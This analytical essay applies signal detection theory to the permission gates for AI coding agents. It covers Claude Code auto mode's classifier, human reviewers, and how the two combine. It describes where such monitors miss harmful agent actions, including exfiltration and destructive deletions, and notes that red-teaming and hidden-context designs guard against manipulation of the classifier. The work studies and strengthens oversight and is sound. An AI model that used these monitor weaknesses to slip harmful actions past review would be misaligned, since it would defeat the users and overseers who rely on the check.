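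In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The user's intent was clear, but the right targets were easy to confuse with the wrong ones, such as a colleague's job with a similar number. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode blocked 19.0% of the harmful ones (a miss rate of 81.0%) and 19.8% of the acceptable ones, so d' is practically zero.

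Part of the explanation is that auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without running the classifier, and these edits made up over a third of the actions. For the actions the classifier did check, the miss rate was 70.3% and the false-alarm rate was 31.9%, so d' was still about zero.

Both tests can be right, because d' is the distance between two groups of actions as a particular reviewer sees them. Ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees are mostly easy to recognise as safe, which puts the two groups far apart. Ji and colleagues placed acceptable and harmful actions right next to each other, and they say their rates are not comparable with those from ordinary use.

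Results vary even within this test. Its counts give a d' of about 1.2 for cancelling jobs and 0.1 for deleting branches, though some of these groups are small. When the task moved from a low-risk setting to a high-risk one, such as from a development queue to a production queue, the hit rate rose from 12% to 25% and the false-alarm rate from 9% to 35%. This means c fell from about 1.3 to 0.5 with no gain in d'. Auto mode became stricter where mistakes do more harm, as it should, but it did not get better at detecting them.

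There are two reasons to be cautious about the d' of zero. First, a language model labelled the harmful actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled cases. Wrong labels pull d' towards zero, although a 12% error rate is far too low to explain a fall from 3.6. Second, the test dates from spring 2026. By August, Anthropic had given the classifier more information about its surroundings, including whether a deletion would discard unsaved work, so the current version may do better.

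With p = 0.1% and B = $2 as before, and ignoring the cost of running the classifier, it is worth having if L is above about $10 at the rates Anthropic measured, or above about $2,100 at the rates Ji and colleagues measured. Refusing everything beats approving everything once L exceeds about $2,000, so the classifier would never be the best policy on Ji and colleagues' tasks. A team that takes d' from one set of actions and applies it to another can be wrong about the break-even loss L* by a factor of 200.

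The same is true of people, though they may have an advantage here. Someone who typed "clean up old branches" knows whether they meant the ones on the server, whereas the classifier has to infer it from the conversation. Ji and colleagues didn't test human reviewers on their tasks, so how much this knowledge helps remains unmeasured.

Consistent with this, Anthropic recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even while making auto mode the default. In an earlier post, it said that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. The testers' 13.6% doesn't contradict this, because few of them seem to have been reviewing carefully. If a harmful action would cost $50,000 and one in 1,000 actions is harmful, each additional percentage point of hit rate is worth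 50 cents per action. An extra minute of reading, at $1, therefore pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by more than two points.

However, high stakes may not be enough to make people read approval prompts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

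## How human reviewers depart from the best criterion

A reviewer who reads every prompt can still put the criterion in the wrong place. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s by changing how often a signal occurs, or the reward for each answer, and measuring how far people shift their criteria. People usually shift them in the right direction, but not far enough.

### How far people move

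Healy and Kubovy (1977), in *A comparison of recognition memory to numerical decision*, used a task that didn't require good eyesight or memory. They showed 12 Yale students five-digit numbers, each supposedly a person's height in tenths of a millimetre, and asked whether the person was a man or a woman. The heights came from two overlapping bell curves with means of 163 and 179.7 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. Men's heights made up half of the numbers in some 40-number blocks and a quarter in others. The students learned the proportion before each block, passed a short quiz on it, and saw the right answer after every response.

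If both errors are equally bad, the best β for answering "man" is 1 when half the heights are men's and 3 when a quarter are. The students' average β was 1.26 in the first case and 1.65 in the second. The criterion is proportional to the logarithm of β, and on that scale the students shifted about a quarter as far as they should have. Because their criterion was already slightly too high in the first case, it was almost halfway from the midpoint (β = 1) to the best criterion in the second.

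Another 12 students had to say whether they had seen a number shortly before. They also knew the proportions, but their β barely changed between the two cases (1.36 and 1.35). A second experiment ruled out the explanation that the memory task was harder. One remaining possibility, according to Healy and Kubovy, is that people needed more practice to learn how the evidence was distributed. That would be a problem at an approval step, where harmful commands may turn up too rarely for a reviewer to learn what they look like.

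Earlier experiments on detecting faint signals had produced similar results. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) cites work by Green in 1960 and by Swets, Tanner and Birdsall in 1961, in which people departed from the best criterion toward giving both answers about equally often. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports the same pattern in a much larger sample, with about 200 people in each of five conditions. Criteria shifted in every condition but always fell short of the point that would have earned the most.

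Criteria can also shift without good reason. Healy and Kubovy reanalysed an older memory experiment in which people rated their confidence. For the middle of the three cut-offs, β rose from 1.03 in the earliest blocks to 1.81 in the latest, while halving the base rate raised it only from 1.35 to 1.52. A similar drift might partly explain why Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

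### Why they stop short

There are several explanations, and they don't all predict the same mistake at an approval step.

Kubovy argues that people misjudge the two distributions and so take their evidence to be stronger than it is. Since the best criterion is ln β*/d', a reviewer who overestimates d' will set the criterion too close to the midpoint. At p = 0.1% and L = 100 × B, the standard reviewer should set it at 1.53. If this reviewer believes their d' is 3 instead of 1.5, they will set it at 0.77, half as far from the midpoint. Overconfident reviewers would therefore reject too much when harm is rare.

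People may also depart from the best criterion because they distort probabilities and rewards. In *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, Ackermann and Landy (2015) had people choose between gambles to measure how each person weighed the two. The same people then looked for a faint pattern that could appear in either of two places, with different probabilities and rewards for each. Their criteria were not close to the best ones, even when the best ones were calculated from their own distorted weights. The criteria were better predicted by how steeply each person's subjective gain rose as the criterion moved away from the neutral point. Ackermann and Landy conclude that people estimate how much they could gain by moving the criterion, and move it accordingly.

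This would make the last part of the shift the hardest to learn. For the standard reviewer at p = 0.1%, raising the criterion gains 0.27B per standard deviation at the midpoint, but only 0.09B halfway to the best criterion. A reviewer learning from experience would also have to notice this gain when only one prompt in a thousand involves a harmful action.

Maddox's *Toward a unified theory of decision criterion learning in perceptual categorization* (2002) combines the steepness of the reward curve with people's desire to be right as well as to earn rewards. This desire helps to explain why people adjust better to base rates than to payoffs, since only a change in the base rate affects which answer is more likely to be right. Winterfeldt and Edwards cite a 1966 experiment by Ulehla and Schmaltz with the same pattern, but suggest that it arose because changing the base rate also changes how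 steep the reward curve is.

Whatever the cause, this difference can reduce the value of review even when the midpoint is the best criterion. At p = 1% and L = 100 × B, the two shifts should almost cancel. Suppose a reviewer makes three-quarters of the shift that the base rate calls for, but only a quarter of the shift that the costs call for. The criterion is then about 1.5, the reviewer catches 22% of harmful actions instead of 78%, and the value of free review falls from 0.55B to 0.21B per action.

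Healy and Kubovy (1981) discuss the tendency to give each answer about as often as it is correct in *Probability matching and the formation of conservative decision rules*. The averages from their 1977 experiment fit this tendency well. They imply that the students answered "man" about 26% of the time when 25% of the heights were men's, although the best criterion would have produced that answer only 14% of the time.

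In that task, matching looks like too small a shift. At an approval step it can be too large a shift, because matching ignores costs. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who matches rejects one in 1,000, but at L = 100 × B the best reviewer rejects about 11. Overconfidence therefore predicts too many rejections here, while matching predicts too few. With a base rate of a quarter and equal costs, both predict too many "yes" answers, so a task with those settings can't distinguish them.

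### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people often miss a target that rarely appears. This is called the low-prevalence effect. Evans and colleagues (2011) found that prevalence also affects the error rates of professionals who screen cell samples for cervical cancer.

People can become much more lenient even if their criteria move too little, because a small shift can cause many misses. Suppose a searcher has d' = 3 and both errors are equally bad. When half the images contain a target, the best criterion is the midpoint, and the searcher misses 7% of targets. When only 1% contain one, the best criterion is 1.53 above the midpoint, and a searcher who uses it misses 51%. A searcher who moves only half that far misses 23%, more than three times the original rate, but still rejects more images than they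 should.

But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be in baggage screening, the midpoint is still the best criterion at a prevalence of 1%, and the rise in misses from 7% to 23% is a mistake. A shift in criterion that is too small for the prevalence alone can therefore be far too large once the harm from misses is counted.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, distinguish the criterion for judging an item from the threshold for giving up the search. In their experiments, both changed with prevalence, while sensitivity stayed about the same. In an approval step, giving up early would mean approving a long script after reading only the first few lines. Making the reviewer more suspicious of what they read would not help them catch a dangerous line they never reached.

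Tests with many harmful actions may therefore overstate how well people catch them in ordinary use. About a third of the commands in scalex.dev's browser game were threats. Players might catch a much smaller share of the threats if only one command in 1,000 were a threat.

### What a misplaced criterion costs

The table gives the value per action of free review relative to approving everything, at p = 0.1% and L = 100 × B. The best criterion is 1.53 for d' = 1.5, 1.15 for d' = 2 and 0.77 for d' = 3.

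| Where the reviewer puts the criterion | d' = 1.5 | d' = 2 | d' = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the midpoint | −0.15B | −0.074B | +0.027B |
| Half as far as the best | −0.015B | +0.009B | +0.057B |
| At the best | +0.010B | +0.028B | +0.065B |
| Half as far again as the best | +0.005B | +0.020B | +0.060B |

The standard reviewer who moves only halfway to the best criterion catches 49% of harmful actions instead of 22%, but also rejects 6.5% of acceptable actions instead of 1.1%. At this base rate, the extra false alarms lose more than the extra catches gain. If B is $10, the step loses 15 cents per action instead of gaining 10 cents. The reviewer has to move about two-thirds of the way to the best criterion before free review is better than no review. A reviewer who moves one and a half times as far as they should still keeps about half of the gain.

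Winterfeldt and Edwards argue that such misplacements seldom matter much because expected value changes very little around its peak, a property they call the "flat maximum". They calculate that when both states are equally common and both errors equally bad, a criterion one standard deviation from the best loses about 10% or less of the achievable earnings. They suggest that this is why the world works as well as it does despite so many poor decisions.

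The calculation is sound, but the 10% is a share of total earnings, most of which people can earn without looking at the evidence. In the 1977 height experiment, when a quarter of the heights were men's, the students' averages imply that they were right about 77.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% at the best criterion. The difference is less than one correct answer in a block of 40. But someone who always answered "woman" would have been right 75% of the time, so looking at the heights could add at most 4.4 percentage points, and the misplaced criterion lost over 40% of that.

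Winterfeldt and Edwards point out that a coin flip earns half of the available money in a balanced task, and suggest measuring losses against the gap between the best strategy and one that ignores the evidence. This is also the right measure for an approval step. In the running example, a reviewer who shifts the criterion only half as far as is best loses 0.026B per action. That is less than 3% of the best reviewer's gain over refusing everything, but about two and a half times the best reviewer's gain over approving everything.

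The flat-maximum argument is a reasonable guide when β* is close to 1 or the reviewer is very good. With d' = 3, a reviewer who shifts the criterion only half as far as they should loses an eighth of the value in the table. The argument fails for a mediocre reviewer looking for rare harm, because the best possible gain is so small that the loss from an ordinary error in setting the criterion can exceed it.

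The criterion may also vary from one prompt to the next. According to Winterfeldt and Edwards, this also lowers the expected value only slightly in a balanced task, even when it reduces the apparent d' from 2.0 to 1.4. The loss is larger when harm is rare. Suppose the standard reviewer's criterion averages 1.53, which is the best criterion for p = 0.1%, but varies with a standard deviation of 1. The false-alarm rate rises from 1.1% to 5.3%, and the value of the step falls from +0.010B to −0.024B per action. An inconsistent reviewer can therefore be worse than no reviewer, even if their criterion is right on average.

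### Reviewers with their own costs

The reviewers discussed so far try to minimise the team's losses and fail, but a reviewer may instead succeed in minimising their own losses. For example, a developer has a low private L/B if their manager complains about slow work but never traces an accident back to an approval, while a security officer who is blamed for every breach but never hears about the delays has a high one.

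Suppose L is 100 × B for the team, but each reviewer bears only part of one of these losses. Each reviewer has a d' of 1.5 and sets the best criterion for their own losses. The table shows how much free review is then worth to the team per action, compared with approving everything.

| Losses the reviewer bears | Reviewer's own L/B | Value at p = 1% | Value at p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of both | 100 | 0.55B | 0.010B |
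| A tenth of the harm, all of the blocking loss | 10 | 0.21B | 0.001B |
| All of the harm, a tenth of the blocking loss | 1,000 | 0.21B | −0.15B |

At a base rate of 1%, blaming reviewers too little for harm is about as bad as blaming them too little for delay. At 0.1%, too little blame for harm makes the reviewer approve nearly everything, which loses the small gain that review could have provided. Too little blame for delay moves the criterion back to the midpoint, and the loss is about 17 times as large. A team that responds to a rare accident by punishing whoever approved the action could easily lose more from needless rejections than it saves by preventing harm.

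Private incentives can also cancel a reviewer's tendency to move the criterion too little. At p = 0.1%, a reviewer who bears a tenth of the harm would serve their own interests best with a criterion of 3.07. If they move only half that far, they reach 1.53, the best criterion for the team. Aligning this reviewer's incentives with the team's without also correcting the tendency to move too little would make the approval step worse.

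Even a fair payoff scheme may have a weak effect. Winterfeldt and Edwards regard payoffs as instructions for trading one error against the other, but think these instructions are usually weak. They add that people like to be right, may try to save effort, and may just be bored. Their main remedy is to raise the stakes on both sides, which leaves the best criterion unchanged but increases the loss from a misplaced one. For an approval step, that would mean making the reviewer care more about both needless rejections and harmful approvals.

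### Reading a reviewer's cost ratio from their behaviour

If a reviewer has chosen the best criterion for their own costs, one can work backwards from their behaviour. Rearranging the formula for β* gives

**implied L/B = (1 − p)/(p × β), where β = e^(c × d').**

At p = 0.1%, for example, a reviewer with β = 1 treats a harmful action as 999 times as bad as a needless rejection, and a reviewer with β = 10 treats it as about 100 times as bad. The formula accounts for differences in sensitivity because it uses d' as well as c. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* also accounts for them, by measuring bias as the distance between a person's criterion and the best one for their sensitivity.

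In Yan's simulated day with an AI assistant, the participants' hit rate of 60% and false-alarm rate of 6% correspond to a β of about 3.3. With a base rate of 7/18, this implies an L/B of about 0.5, so participants acted as if a needless rejection were twice as bad as letting the assistant overstep.

The participants may not have felt that way. They didn't know the base rate, and if they thought one action in ten went too far, the implied ratio is nearly 3. They may also have moved their criterion too little, like the students judging heights. If they moved it only half as far as their costs required, the ratio at the true base rate is about 0.15. So we can infer what reviewers care about from an observed β only if they know the base rate and move their criterion as far as their costs require.

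The method also fails if people don't read the prompts. Anthropic's testers had a β of about 3.2, assuming their false-alarm rate matched the rate in everyday use. At p = 0.1%, this implies that they considered harm over 300 times as bad as a needless rejection, which is hard to believe because they had nothing at stake. A better explanation is that unread prompts lowered their measured d' and pulled β towards 1.

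A team could get a more trustworthy figure by giving its reviewers a set of test prompts, telling them how many are harmful and checking that they read each one. If the implied ratio is far from the team's own estimate of L/B, either the reviewers' incentives differ from the team's or they are adjusting too little for the base rate. Running the test at two known base rates helps to tell these apart, because reviewers who adjust fully will change β by the same factor as the odds, however they personally weigh losses against benefits.

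### What displays and instructions change

The design of a prompt can affect both a reviewer's sensitivity and their criterion. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023), a study from Dresden, describes two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. The first varied what people learned before they started, and the second varied how the information appeared during the task. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors. In an approval step, it would matter whether such a change raises sensitivity or only makes people reject more, because changing the criterion helps only if it was wrong to begin with.

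Telling people to be careful may not help. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people sort images into two categories, first alone and then with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Some people judged whether a picture was real or AI-generated, and others sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell to 45% in the middle and then recovered. Everyone was told that the AI was good but made occasional mistakes. One group was also told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

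Accepting the advice is similar to approving an action, so wrong advice can count as the signal. The warned group rejected 55.8% of the wrong advice and 14.9% of the correct advice, compared with 54.0% and 14.1% for the other group. The warning had almost no effect on d', which was about 1.2 in both groups, or on the criterion, which was 0.45 in the warned group and 0.49 in the other.

Peters and Scharlau measured how much the advice improved people's sorting and found that sensitivity rose by 0.85 in the group that was cautioned and by 0.89 in the group that was not. Only one of their four experiments showed the benefit they had expected. They note that people saw the warning only before the task began, and they cite another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance. The stakes were also low, although the three best performers received a bonus.

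Their counts also provide a real example of a misplaced criterion. About 20% of the advice was wrong, and the participants were right 79.3% of the time, slightly less than the 79.7% they would have achieved by accepting all of it. With a d' of 1.2, they could clearly tell good advice from bad to some extent, and the best criterion would have made them right about 82% of the time. But that criterion is about 1.2, and they had moved only 40% of the way to it from the midpoint. This calculation is rough because it pools people of different skill and the quality of the advice changed during the experiment. Still, it suggests that insufficient adjustment can cancel all the benefit of a reviewer's judgment in practice.

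Extra information about an action can also shift the criterion in the wrong direction. In the September 2026 experiment on language-model reviewers by Chen and colleagues, a detailed account of the work raised the average false-alarm rate across the five models from 39% to 60%, while misses fell from 1.4% to zero. The criterion moved from −0.94 to about −1.6, and the implied L/B rose from about 10 to about 70, even though the stakes had not changed. These estimates are imprecise because the hit rates were close to 100%.

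Chen and colleagues calculate that, in a test where half the recommendations are wrong, the detailed account is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same but only 1% of actions were harmful, a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as bad, because there would be 99 acceptable actions for each harmful one. A display that does well in a balanced test can therefore be a bad choice for an approval step when harmful actions are rare.

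Labeling the evidence was a much simpler change and worked better. The models had to check each recommendation against customer reviews, which in half of the trials had no label showing which restaurant they described. Adding the label cut false alarms by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three models most affected by detailed accounts, and the models still caught nearly all the errors. The other two models, both versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, had changed little in response to detailed accounts. The equivalent for the branch deletion would be to state in the prompt whether each branch is on the shared server or only on the user's machine. Chen and colleagues did not test people on these tasks, so it is unclear whether a detailed account would make a human reviewer stricter too, or more trusting.

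## A human reviewer combined with an automated check

A team that uses a classifier like auto mode's can still have a person review the actions it passes or the actions it blocks. Sorkin and Woods's model of alarms and operators fits this arrangement, because in it a machine applies a cut-off to its own evidence and a person then applies another cut-off to their own. Douer and Meyer used the same structure to model a weapons operator who receives the machine's classification and makes the final decision.

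### Two criteria instead of one

The machine's verdict changes the base rate. Let H_m and F_m be the machine's hit and false-alarm rates. Of all proposed actions, the machine flags a share pH_m that are harmful and a share (1 − p)F_m that are acceptable. The odds of harm among flagged actions are therefore

[p/(1 − p)] × (H_m/F_m),

and among the actions the machine passes they are

[p/(1 − p)] × (1 − H_m)/(1 − F_m).

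The best likelihood-ratio criterion is B/L divided by the odds of harm, so a reviewer who knows the verdict needs two of them:

**β_flagged = β* × F_m/H_m  and  β_passed = β* × (1 − F_m)/(1 − H_m),**

where β* is the best criterion without the machine. Dividing the logarithm of each by the reviewer's d' gives the two cut-offs on the suspicion scale. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, credit this "contingent criterion" model to Robinson and Sorkin and describe it as the usual account of how people work with yes-or-no aids.

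Suppose p = 0.1%, L = 100 × B, H_m = 0.89 and F_m = 0.004. The hit rate, H_m, is the share of planted commands that auto mode blocked in Anthropic's experiment. The false-alarm rate, F_m, comes from ordinary employee actions that Anthropic ran through an earlier version of the classifier. Nobody has measured both rates on the same set of actions. Together they imply a d' of 3.9, which is probably too high for ambiguous requests, where Ji and colleagues found a d' of about zero.

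| | All actions | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 100,000 | 489 | 99,511 |
| Harmful | 100 | 89 | 11 |
| Share harmful | 0.1% | 18% | 0.011% |
| Best β | 10 | 0.045 | 90 |
| Best c for d' = 1.5 | 1.53 | −2.07 | 3.00 |
| Reviewer's hit rate H | 0.22 | 0.998 | 0.012 |
| Reviewer's false-alarm rate F | 0.011 | 0.91 | 0.0001 |

The standard reviewer should confirm nearly every flag, including 91% of the mistaken ones, and should almost never reject an action the machine has passed. The reviewer's criteria for flagged and passed actions are 5.1 standard deviations apart. This gap depends only on the machine's two rates and the reviewer's d', because a change in p, L or B moves both criteria by the same amount.

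At L = 100 × B, a flag that is right 18% of the time is far above the break-even point of 0.99%. Even so, a reviewer who notices that the other 82% of flags are false alarms may feel that confirming them is wrong. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, mention the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to a rogue trader in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. They add that anti-fraud systems often produce so many false alarms that staff become less inclined to act on them.

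### Where to put the person

The machine in the example is worth pH_mL − (1 − p)F_mB, or 0.085B, per action on its own, which is more than eight times what the standard reviewer achieves alone with the best criterion.

Suppose the person reviews only the actions that the machine passes. Per proposed action, this adds

p(1 − H_m)HL − (1 − p)(1 − F_m)FB − s_p × k,

where s_p is the share of actions passed. Only 11 harmful actions in 100,000 are left to catch, so even a perfect reviewer could add no more than 0.011B before the review cost. If B is $10, that is 11 cents, or less than seven seconds of reading at $60 an hour. The standard reviewer with the best criterion adds 0.00005B, and the same reviewer with the criterion at the midpoint loses 0.22B, mostly by rejecting acceptable actions that the machine had rightly passed.

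Reviewing flagged actions takes much less time, since there are fewer than five in every 1,000. The person can now release an action, which means overruling the block and letting it run. Releasing an acceptable action recovers B and releasing a harmful one loses L, so this position adds

(1 − p)F_m(1 − F)B − pH_m(1 − H)L − s_f × k,

where s_f is the share flagged. Ignoring k, the result is positive only if

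**(1 − F)/(1 − H) > (H_m/F_m) / β*.**

The left side is the probability that the person releases an acceptable action divided by the probability that they release a harmful one. The right side is 22 in the example. It rises as the machine improves, so the person has to be better at telling acceptable actions from harmful ones before the power to overrule the machine helps.

| Person who reviews flagged actions | Acceptable actions released | Harmful actions released | Value per flagged action |
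|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reviewer, best criterion | 9% | 0.2% | +0.03B |
| Standard reviewer, criterion at the midpoint | 77% | 23% | −3.5B |
| Reviewer with the estimated rates of Anthropic's testers | 97% | 86% | −15B |

A reviewer who keeps the criterion at the midpoint would need a d' of 3.4 to break even. The last reviewer in the table reduces the whole system's value per action from 0.085B to 0.012B. This case is pessimistic, because Anthropic's testers did not know which commands the classifier had blocked, and a warning might have made them read more carefully. But a reviewer who clicks "approve" by habit can undo most of a good classifier's benefit, even while reading very few prompts.

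Overruling a block is safer when the stakes are lower. The midpoint reviewer breaks even at L = 15 × B, so a person with moderate judgment can usefully release blocked actions whose consequences are easy to reverse.

Anthropic designed the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode never to approve data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service, so users cannot release such an action without leaving auto mode or running the command by hand. For other blocks, Claude Code usually looks for a safer route or asks the user, and it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The prompts after that return probably contain an unusually high share of harmful actions, so users need a lower criterion for judging an action harmful than the one they learned from ordinary prompts.

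Reviewing passed actions makes more sense when the stakes are very high. At L = 10,000 × B, or $100,000 if B is $10, a base rate of 0.011% is close to the break-even point. The standard reviewer at the midpoint gains about 0.6B per passed action compared with letting the action run. This assumes the reviewer is as good at spotting harmful actions that got past the automated check as at spotting any others.

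### How much of the decision is the person's

ResQu uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability, to quantify the person's influence on the final decision. The person's responsibility is the entropy of the decision once the machine's verdict is known, divided by the entropy of the decision when the verdict is unknown. Responsibility is 0 if the verdict always determines the decision and 1 if the two are unrelated.

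Douer and Meyer prove that a person's responsibility falls as the machine's sensitivity rises and grows with the person's own sensitivity, provided that the person is rational and knows how good the machine is. In their numerical example, where a fifth of the cases are targets, responsibility drops below 20% once the machine's d' is more than twice the person's. When the two d' values are equal, responsibility is 40–60% if both are high and 60–80% if both are low, because a poor machine adds little even when the person is a poor judge.

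The standard reviewer in the example above has a responsibility of about 8% when using the best criterion after each machine verdict. Ignoring the machine and keeping the criterion at the midpoint raises responsibility to almost 100%, but results in a loss of 0.15B per action instead of a gain of 0.085B. High responsibility in this sense is therefore a poor goal for an approval step.

In a similar case from Douer and Meyer's results, the operator's responsibility is below 10% when the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator and both use the same payoffs for the outcomes. If different payoffs make their criteria differ by more than a factor of ten, the operator's responsibility rises to 40–50%. The operator has more influence because the machine is set for the wrong trade-off, while the operator's ability to detect targets is unchanged.

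### When both miss the same commands

These calculations assume that the person's errors are unrelated to the machine's. Anthropic's experiment allows a partial check, because the classifier judged the same commands as the testers:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

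The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. If the testers' errors were independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. If the 1,053 trials can be treated as separate, a shortfall that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so some commands were probably hard for both the testers and the classifier to catch.

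Blocking a command whenever either the tester or the classifier objects would raise the hit rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If every tester can overrule the classifier, a command is blocked only when both object, which would cut the hit rate to 13%.

The overlap in errors makes it even harder to justify having a person review what the classifier has passed. Under the assumptions that gave a break-even loss of $1,200 for approval prompts alone, the break-even loss is about $28,000 when the classifier screens first. It would be about $11,000 if the reviewer's and classifier's errors were independent.

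Correlation also limits what an ideal combination could achieve. Douer and Meyer cite Pollack and Madans's result that two detectors with uncorrelated evidence have a joint d' of at most √(d'_m² + d'_h²), where m is the machine and h the human. Suppose instead that their evidence has a correlation of ρ among actions of the same kind. Subtracting from the person's evidence whatever the machine's evidence already predicts leaves a separation of d'_h − ρd'_m and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). The joint d' is then

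√[d'_m² + (d'_h − ρd'_m)²/(1 − ρ²)].

The reviewer adds nothing when the correlation ρ equals d'_h/d'_m. With a machine d' of 3.9, that correlation is 0.39 for the standard reviewer and 0.2 for a reviewer with the testers' d' of about 0.8. Fitting a pair of correlated bell curves to the table above gives a correlation of about 0.3, so on these figures the testers' judgment may have added nothing to the classifier's.

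I would not put much weight on that conclusion, because the experiment covers only dangerous commands. The formula also requires the correlation among acceptable commands, and nobody recorded whether the testers and the classifier would flag the same harmless ones. Anthropic did not say how many different commands it planted. If most of the 116 misses involved two or three commands, the overlap might disappear with a different set of commands.

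Inattention also makes the raw table harder to interpret, because approving a command without reading it is no evidence of how hard the command is to judge. If testers read about 15% of the prompts and caught 88% of the dangerous commands they read, as guessed earlier, then among those commands they would have caught 95% of the ones the classifier blocked and a third of the ones it missed. Careful readers and the classifier could therefore overlap much more than the raw table suggests.

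The overlap might also be weaker for people working on their own projects. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. The user would know what they had agreed to, but a tester reading a planted command could not.

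The classifier also gets less information than the user. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and tool outputs from its input so that neither the agent nor a hostile web page can influence the classifier to approve an action. As a result, when the agent tries to cancel a job, the classifier can't determine whether the job number came from a real query or was made up. A user who checks where such details came from is a more useful second detector than one who rereads the command for obvious danger.

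### An eager filter followed by a careful check

Two automated checks can also work in sequence. The classifier's first stage is instructed to err towards blocking, and gives a quick yes or no without reasoning. The second stage handles only the actions the first stage flags, and reasons before deciding. Anthropic reports that adding the second stage cut false alarms on ordinary actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised misses on 52 real harmful actions from 6.6% to 17%.

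A higher criterion should produce fewer false alarms and more misses. To check whether this fully explains the change, one can calculate how the first stage would perform if its d' stayed the same and its criterion rose until false alarms fell to 0.4%. The last column assumes p = 0.1% and L = 100 × B.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Value per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | 2.9 | −0.07 | 0.008B |
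| First stage with a higher criterion (hypothetical) | 59% | 0.4% | 2.9 | 1.21 | 0.055B |
| Both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 3.6 | 0.85 | 0.079B |

A change of criterion alone would have raised misses to 41%, but the actual figure is 17%, which suggests that the second stage also distinguishes the actions better. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. With the same false-alarm rates, this implies a similar gain in d' of about 0.8.

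However, the separation relies on the equal-variance model. If harmful actions were about 2.3 times as varied as acceptable ones, both operating points for the real harmful actions would also fit a single ROC curve, with no gain in sensitivity. That ratio is well above the 1.3 in the cancer-screening example, so I think a real gain is more likely, especially as the second stage reasons about each case. More operating points from each stage would settle whether the gain is real.

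A later improvement is harder to interpret. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on those examples fell from 12% to 7%. The main change was giving the classifier more context, which could well raise its d'. But a lower criterion would also reduce misses, and Anthropic did not report how often the new version blocked acceptable actions.

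The first stage illustrates Sorkin and Woods's result that the best alarm setting for the machine alone is usually not the best for the whole system. Used alone, the first stage would be worth 0.061B per action with its best criterion, compared with 0.008B with the criterion used here. A low criterion suits a filter because the second stage removes most of the false alarms, while a harmful action that the filter passes is not checked again.

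The same reasoning applies if the second detector is a person. Of the actions the first stage flags, 1.1% are harmful, close to the 0.99% at which review is most useful. If the standard reviewer read only those actions, 86 in every 1,000, the combination would be worth 0.053B per action before review costs. Reading all 1,000 without a filter is worth 0.010B per action. In practice the gain would be smaller, because acceptable actions that look suspicious to a machine often look suspicious to people too.

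A team that wants a human reviewer should probably set the automated check to flag more than it would if used alone. The full classifier's flags are already so reliable that an ordinary reviewer can hardly improve on them.

### How people use a machine's verdict

People benefit less from such aids than they could. Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments, each with 36 to 40 participants, who judged whether an image of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. On some trials they first saw the judgment of an aid they knew was right 93% of the time (d' = 3). Participants' d' was about 2 without the aid, and the aid raised it by 0.48 to 0.58. With the best pair of criteria, it would have risen by a further 0.65 to 0.75.

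The participants would have done better on average by copying the aid. They adjusted their criteria to its verdict, but only about half as far as they should have. Telling them how strong the aid's evidence was on each trial made no clear difference, and neither did awarding points for right answers.

Suppose the standard reviewer in the approval example starts from the best unaided criterion of 1.53 and moves halfway to the best criterion for flagged actions, which puts them at −0.27. This reviewer releases 15% of the harmful actions that the machine blocked and loses about 2.3B per flagged action. The power to overrule the machine does harm until the reviewer moves almost nine-tenths of the way.

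Reviewers may use an automated check less efficiently as it becomes more reliable. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved performance. But people came close to ideal performance with the 60% aid, because ignoring it was nearly the best strategy, and fell far short with the other two. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, similarly found the largest shortfall when the aid was most reliable and the task most difficult. A reviewer who judges obscure commands with help from a strong classifier works under similar conditions.

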